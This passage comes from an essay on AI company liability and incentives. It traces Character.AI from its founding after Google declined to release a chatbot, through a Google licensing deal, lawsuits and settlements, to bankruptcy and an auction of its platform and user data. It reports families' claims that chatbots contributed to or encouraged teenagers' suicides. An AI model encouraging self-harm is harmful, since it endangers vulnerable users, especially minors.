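Google's early caution indirectly helped to create a much weaker competitor. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a chatbot at Google and left after the company refused to release it. They founded Character.AI, which had no search business to protect, and brought similar technology to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT's release. Users could talk to invented characters, and some became emotionally attached to them. Even if a valuable franchise makes one firm careful, the risk may move to another when a few skilled employees can leave and start a new company.

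Investors soon valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay a reported $2.7 billion to license its technology and hire its founders back, and much of the money went to the founders and investors. Two months later, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, arguing that one of the company's chatbots had contributed to his death. Other families also sued, and in January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle several of the cases.

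Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The winning bid was only slightly more than the $29 million a jury awarded the family of one Boeing passenger, and a bankrupt company's other creditors also have claims on the money. By the end Character.AI was close to the judgment-proof firm in Shavell's theory, since a few large awards could have exceeded the value of everything it owned.

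The company's original owners had less reason to fear this outcome than its former valuation suggests. Many had received money from the Google deal before the first family sued, and they would ordinarily keep it despite the later collapse.

Character.AI's troubles had causes besides lawsuits and a lack of money. It had also lost its founders and had to compete with the chatbots of much larger companies. It became more careful in at least one respect as its position weakened. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuits and pressure from regulators threatened its remaining business, so even a weak firm could have a strong reason to act.

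The bankrupt company says that its platform will keep running and that users' data will go to the buyer, except for under-18s' accounts and data. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale of users' chats. A failing firm has to raise money for its creditors, which can create a new risk for customers if their private conversations are among its most valuable assets.

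The Future of Life Institute reports that families have also sued two richer developers, OpenAI and Google, over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. Google can afford to pay far more than Character.AI could, which is better for the victims, but the payments may also matter less to it. At its 2025 rate of profit, Alphabet earns $32 million in just over two hours. A payment of that size would not make Google much more careful unless the case also threatened to drive away customers or bring in stricter laws.
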